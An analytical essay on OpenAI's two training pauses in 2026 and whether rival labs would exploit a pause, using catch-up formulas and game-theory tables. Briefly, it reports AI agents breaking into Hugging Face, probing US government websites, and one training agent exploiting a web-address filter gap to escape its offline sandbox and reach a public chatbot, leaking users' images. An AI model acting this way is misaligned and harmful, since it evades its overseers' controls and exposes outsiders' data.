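OpenAI halted some of its most advanced training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon carried on, and their written promises did not require them to join in. These halts are the closest thing yet to a test of what the four would do if the leading developers paused.

### What OpenAI stopped

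OpenAI (2026), in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, gave two reasons for the first halt. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and early tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the critical level for hacking in OpenAI's safety framework. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and used the time to secure its research systems and monitor more of the work. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold while researchers did smaller runs to check how the models behaved.

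OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covered. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a rule that could cause more halts. Staff must immediately pause a run if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm.

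Customers did not wait long, however. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, when Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that heavy use of the model had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

Anthropic did not pause in August. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, it said it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* pointed out that neither company was really stopping and that both were preparing to go public.

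The second halt began with an accident on 20 September. OpenAI was training an agent to search a stored copy of the web, with no access to the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the agent found a gap in the filter controlling which web addresses a program can look up, and used it to reach a public chatbot service. Users' images leaked as a result, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools.

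*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported the wider pause on 26 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and expected to "hit pause" again in future. It resumed training on 1 October. *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (Radar Digital, 2026) gives the length of the suspension as 11 days, but the wider pause was shorter because OpenAI decided on it some time after the accident.

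OpenAI did not announce until 23 October that it had resumed training. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that on 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. The 11-day pause was long enough to fix the known fault, but evidently not to find the others.

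Neither Anthropic nor Google announced a pause during those 11 days. Two weeks before OpenAI's pause became public, Siddiqui reported that Altman had told staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, but OpenAI paused alone. In November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, complained that the company often had to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed the same standards. They said, without giving a figure, that the September pause had done real harm to OpenAI's competitive position, according to 新智元's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026).

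### What the other four did

The table sets OpenAI's pause beside the main things the four companies released or announced from 12 September to early December.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September | Microsoft | Publishes its draft Code of Conduct for models |
| 17 September | Amazon | Asks for testing and safeguards, but no slowdown |
| **20 September** | **OpenAI** | **Stops one training run, and later the rest of its most advanced training** |
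| 25 September | Meta | Zuckerberg says it is building a five-gigawatt training cluster |
| 29 September | Meta, xAI | Sign the White House accord |
| **1 October** | **OpenAI** | **Resumes training** |
| 12 October | Meta | Releases Muse Wonder, its most capable series |
| 15 October | Meta | Publishes the weights of Muse Spark Open |
| 9 November | Microsoft | Signs the Paris Call |
| 10 November | xAI | Musk ranks the unreleased Grok 4.8 below Claude Opus 5.5 |
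| November | xAI | SpaceX plans $74 billion of data centres in Arizona and Texas |
| 1 December | Amazon | Opens re:Invent with its plans for AI agents |
| By 3 December | Amazon | Has its open-weight model Ergo on the market |
| Early December | xAI | SpaceX renames Cursor, which it bought in August, Grok Build |

None of the four companies announced that it was slowing its training, and none is known to have cited OpenAI's pause as a reason for anything on this list.

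Meta seems to have ignored OpenAI's pause rather than exploited it. Of the companies, it looks most like one that sped up, because it released its best model 11 days after OpenAI resumed. But nobody plans, trains and tests a series like Muse Wonder in three weeks, so Meta must have been well into the work before OpenAI's accident. xAI had a poor autumn, though Musk still expected Grok 5 to pass Claude Opus 5.5 early in 2027.

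The companies' spending plans also continued. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) put 2026 capital spending at about $220 billion for Amazon, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. Spread evenly over the year, that is about $16 billion combined in 11 days. At its third-quarter rate, SpaceX's spending on AI infrastructure would add about $2 billion over the same number of days. Some of Amazon's money goes to warehouses, and the companies had settled most of these plans before September. The figures therefore don't measure how anyone reacted to OpenAI, but they do show how much computing power the followers are adding while a leader waits.

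### How much ground a follower gains

Suppose a follower trails the leaders by L months and improves at s times the leaders' normal pace. If all the leaders stop, the follower catches up after L/s months.

Six months is a realistic value for L. On 3 December the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Ergo was about six months behind the best closed models available to the public. If Amazon normally moves at the leaders' pace, so that s is 1, a six-month pause by all the leaders would close the gap, and an eleven-day pause would close about 6 per cent of it.

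If the leaders slow down without stopping, the follower closes the gap only at the difference between its pace and theirs. If they continue at a fraction f of their normal pace, the follower catches up in L/(s − f) months when s is larger than f, and otherwise never does.

| What happens | Follower's pace (s) | Time to close a six-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| All leaders stop | 1 | 6 months |
| All leaders stop, and the follower speeds up | 1.5 | 4 months |
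| All leaders stop, and the follower loses a third of its pace without them | 0.67 | 9 months |
| All leaders go at half speed | 1 | 12 months |
| Everyone goes at half speed, including the follower | 0.5 | Never |
| Only OpenAI stops | 1 | Never, though the follower passes OpenAI after 6 months |

The last row is closest to what happened in September. Anthropic and Google kept moving, so the best available model kept improving, and a follower moving at the same pace got no closer to it and gained only on OpenAI. A one-company pause mainly benefits the other leaders, which are only weeks behind and can take the paused company's customers almost at once.

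The third row matters to followers that learn from the leaders' models, through distillation or by copying methods that work. If the leaders stop training but keep selling access, these followers have less to learn as they catch up. If the leaders also withdraw access, the followers slow down sooner.

Losing income could have a similar effect. If SpaceX lost part of its income from Anthropic and Grok's progress slowed to four-fifths of its normal pace as a result, xAI would need seven and a half months to close the gap instead of six, unless it made up the difference by training Grok on the computers Anthropic gave back.

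The formula probably overstates how much a follower gains, because the leader's researchers can use a pause in training to plan better experiments. If OpenAI later won back half the time it lost in its 11-day pause, a company six months behind would have closed about 3 per cent of the gap.

OpenAI has proposed a limit that applies above a set level of capability, which is the kind of pause that most helps companies behind the leader. Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. About eight days earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested how to measure such limits. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes his proposal to use log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece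 of text, so a lower score means a better model. Companies would agree not to go below a certain score until they reached a concrete milestone, such as a better way to monitor what models are thinking.

新智元 gives OpenAI's scores as 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.73 for a model that OpenAI has not released. Pachocki expects transformative new abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. Suppose the industry set its limit at 0.70. The score fell from 0.99 by less than 0.10 by the end of 2025, so it has fallen by at least 0.16 since, or about 0.015 a month. At that rate OpenAI would reach the limit in two months, and a company six months behind would reach it in eight. If the milestone took longer than eight months, OpenAI would lose its entire lead over that company.

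OpenAI must think the safety gained is worth that, or expect to reach the milestone quickly. Measurement is also a problem. Models read text in short pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide each word into more of them, which lowers their score per token. A comparison that ignored this would make Anthropic seem closer to the limit than it is, and it would have to stop early. 凤凰网科技 notes that OpenAI's published scores come from tests on its internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Pachocki did propose using other measurements as well.

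### Two games

Whether a follower would use a pause this way depends on what it wants, which two simple models from game theory can describe. In each, two companies, A and B, decide separately whether to stop. Each company ranks the four possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), and A's number is listed first.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each company would most like to continue while the other stops.

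| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B stops, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by stopping. If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and 1 by stopping. So A continues whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Both end up with 2, although each would have got 3 if both had stopped. A promise does not help, because each would gain by breaking it. The companies need an enforced agreement, with a penalty large enough that a company that cheats is worse off than if it had complied.

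In the assurance game, which game theorists also call the stag hunt, each company would most like both to stop.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A continues** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A wants to stop if B stops and to continue if B continues. If we treat the numbers as amounts and let p be the chance that B stops, A expects 1 + 3p from stopping and 2 + p from continuing, so it should stop when p is more than one half. If stopping alone were much worse, say −2 instead of 1, A would need to be more than 80 per cent sure that B would stop.

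That confidence is harder to reach when more companies are involved. If A has five rivals and thinks each is 90 per cent likely to keep its word, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is about 59 per cent. That is enough with the numbers in the table but not with the harsher ones. Embedded evaluators can raise p without any penalty. OpenAI's complaint that it cannot see other laboratories' standards is also about p.

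The two companies may have different preferences. Suppose the leader has those in the assurance table and the follower has those in the prisoner's dilemma. The follower will continue, and the leader, knowing this, will continue too, though it sincerely wanted to stop. A single determined follower that is able to catch up can therefore keep everyone racing. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* warned in October that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it is to get all the frontier developers to agree on pacing.

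### Which game each leader describes

Zuckerberg's statements fit neither table exactly. He says Meta should keep going unless it finds a problem of its own, which is how a company behaves in the prisoner's dilemma. But companies in that game would still prefer that everyone stop, and he has not expressed that preference. If he prefers everyone continuing to everyone stopping, game theorists call the situation deadlock, and verification and enforcement would not make him want an agreement. Only a law could then slow Meta down. The evidence that he has this preference is weaker than it looks, because he has mostly argued against an agreement that would hold Meta behind its rivals, and he now considers Meta to be at the frontier. He has also acknowledged that taking more time could be safer if the American lead were longer.

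Musk describes an assurance game when he says that he races because others will. His conduct doesn't show whether he means it, because a company that expects its rivals to continue will continue in either game. To find out which game he is playing, somebody would have to offer him a pause that he believed the others would keep, and he distrusts OpenAI so much that it is hard to imagine one. With the numbers in the table, if he thought OpenAI only 40 per cent likely to keep its word, he would go on training Grok even if he sincerely preferred that everyone stop.

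Suleyman's phrase "collective action problem" could describe either game. He proposes coordination but has not said whether Microsoft would need penalties or only reassurance. His promise to abandon a system that Microsoft cannot align fits neither game, because it does not depend on what rivals do. Nadella has welcomed pacing, which fits the assurance game a little better, and Microsoft's stake in OpenAI somewhat reduces its temptation to continue while OpenAI stops. Neither executive has said how Microsoft would rank the four outcomes.

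Amazon has given the least evidence of its position. Its spokesperson's remark about acting "collectively" suggests an assurance game about testing, not about pace. The best clue about pace is DeSantis's hope, quoted by Stan (2026) in *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*, that Amazon will be "in the conversation about leading models in the coming year", which is a milder ambition than overtaking everyone. Jassy and Garman, who would presumably make the decision, have not discussed it.

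### What 11 days cannot show

The four companies had almost no time to exploit OpenAI's pause in September, so their conduct then does not show that they wouldn't exploit a longer one. The public learned of the wider halt about five days before it ended, and OpenAI had said that it intended to resume. Musk's company took 122 days to build Colossus, which was unusually fast. Rearranging training or buying more chips to exploit a pause would be worthwhile only if a company expected the pause to last several months.

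The four companies did not refuse to join OpenAI's pause. OpenAI stopped because of a fault in its own systems and did not publicly ask anyone else to stop, so a rival that had found no such fault had no obvious reason to do so. The government did not ask either. Condon reported that Trump said the same week that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

OpenAI's decision to pause alone does not show that it would keep to a joint pause. In both tables, a company gains by continuing when its rivals do, but OpenAI had a lot to lose by continuing after a break-in, with its network controls failing. An embarrassed company under threat of regulation may stop for its own sake, but it might not stop for the sake of an agreement when nothing is wrong in its own laboratory.

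The list of releases is also a poor guide to what was happening in training. A model released in October reflects decisions from the spring or summer, and a model started during OpenAI's pause might not appear until 2027. Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon do not publish their training schedules, and none of them has announced embedded evaluators who could have seen a change of plan.

Anthropic's current delay should be a little more informative. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the company is holding back pretraining mainly to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, not because of a particular incident. The delay lasts at least six weeks, nearly four times as long as OpenAI's autumn halt. If every leader matched it, a follower six months behind could close up to 23 per cent of the gap. Rivals have known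 about the delay since 30 November and know that it should last until January, so they have had at least some chance to respond. If one of them brings a large training run forward, outsiders will probably find out only when it releases the model.
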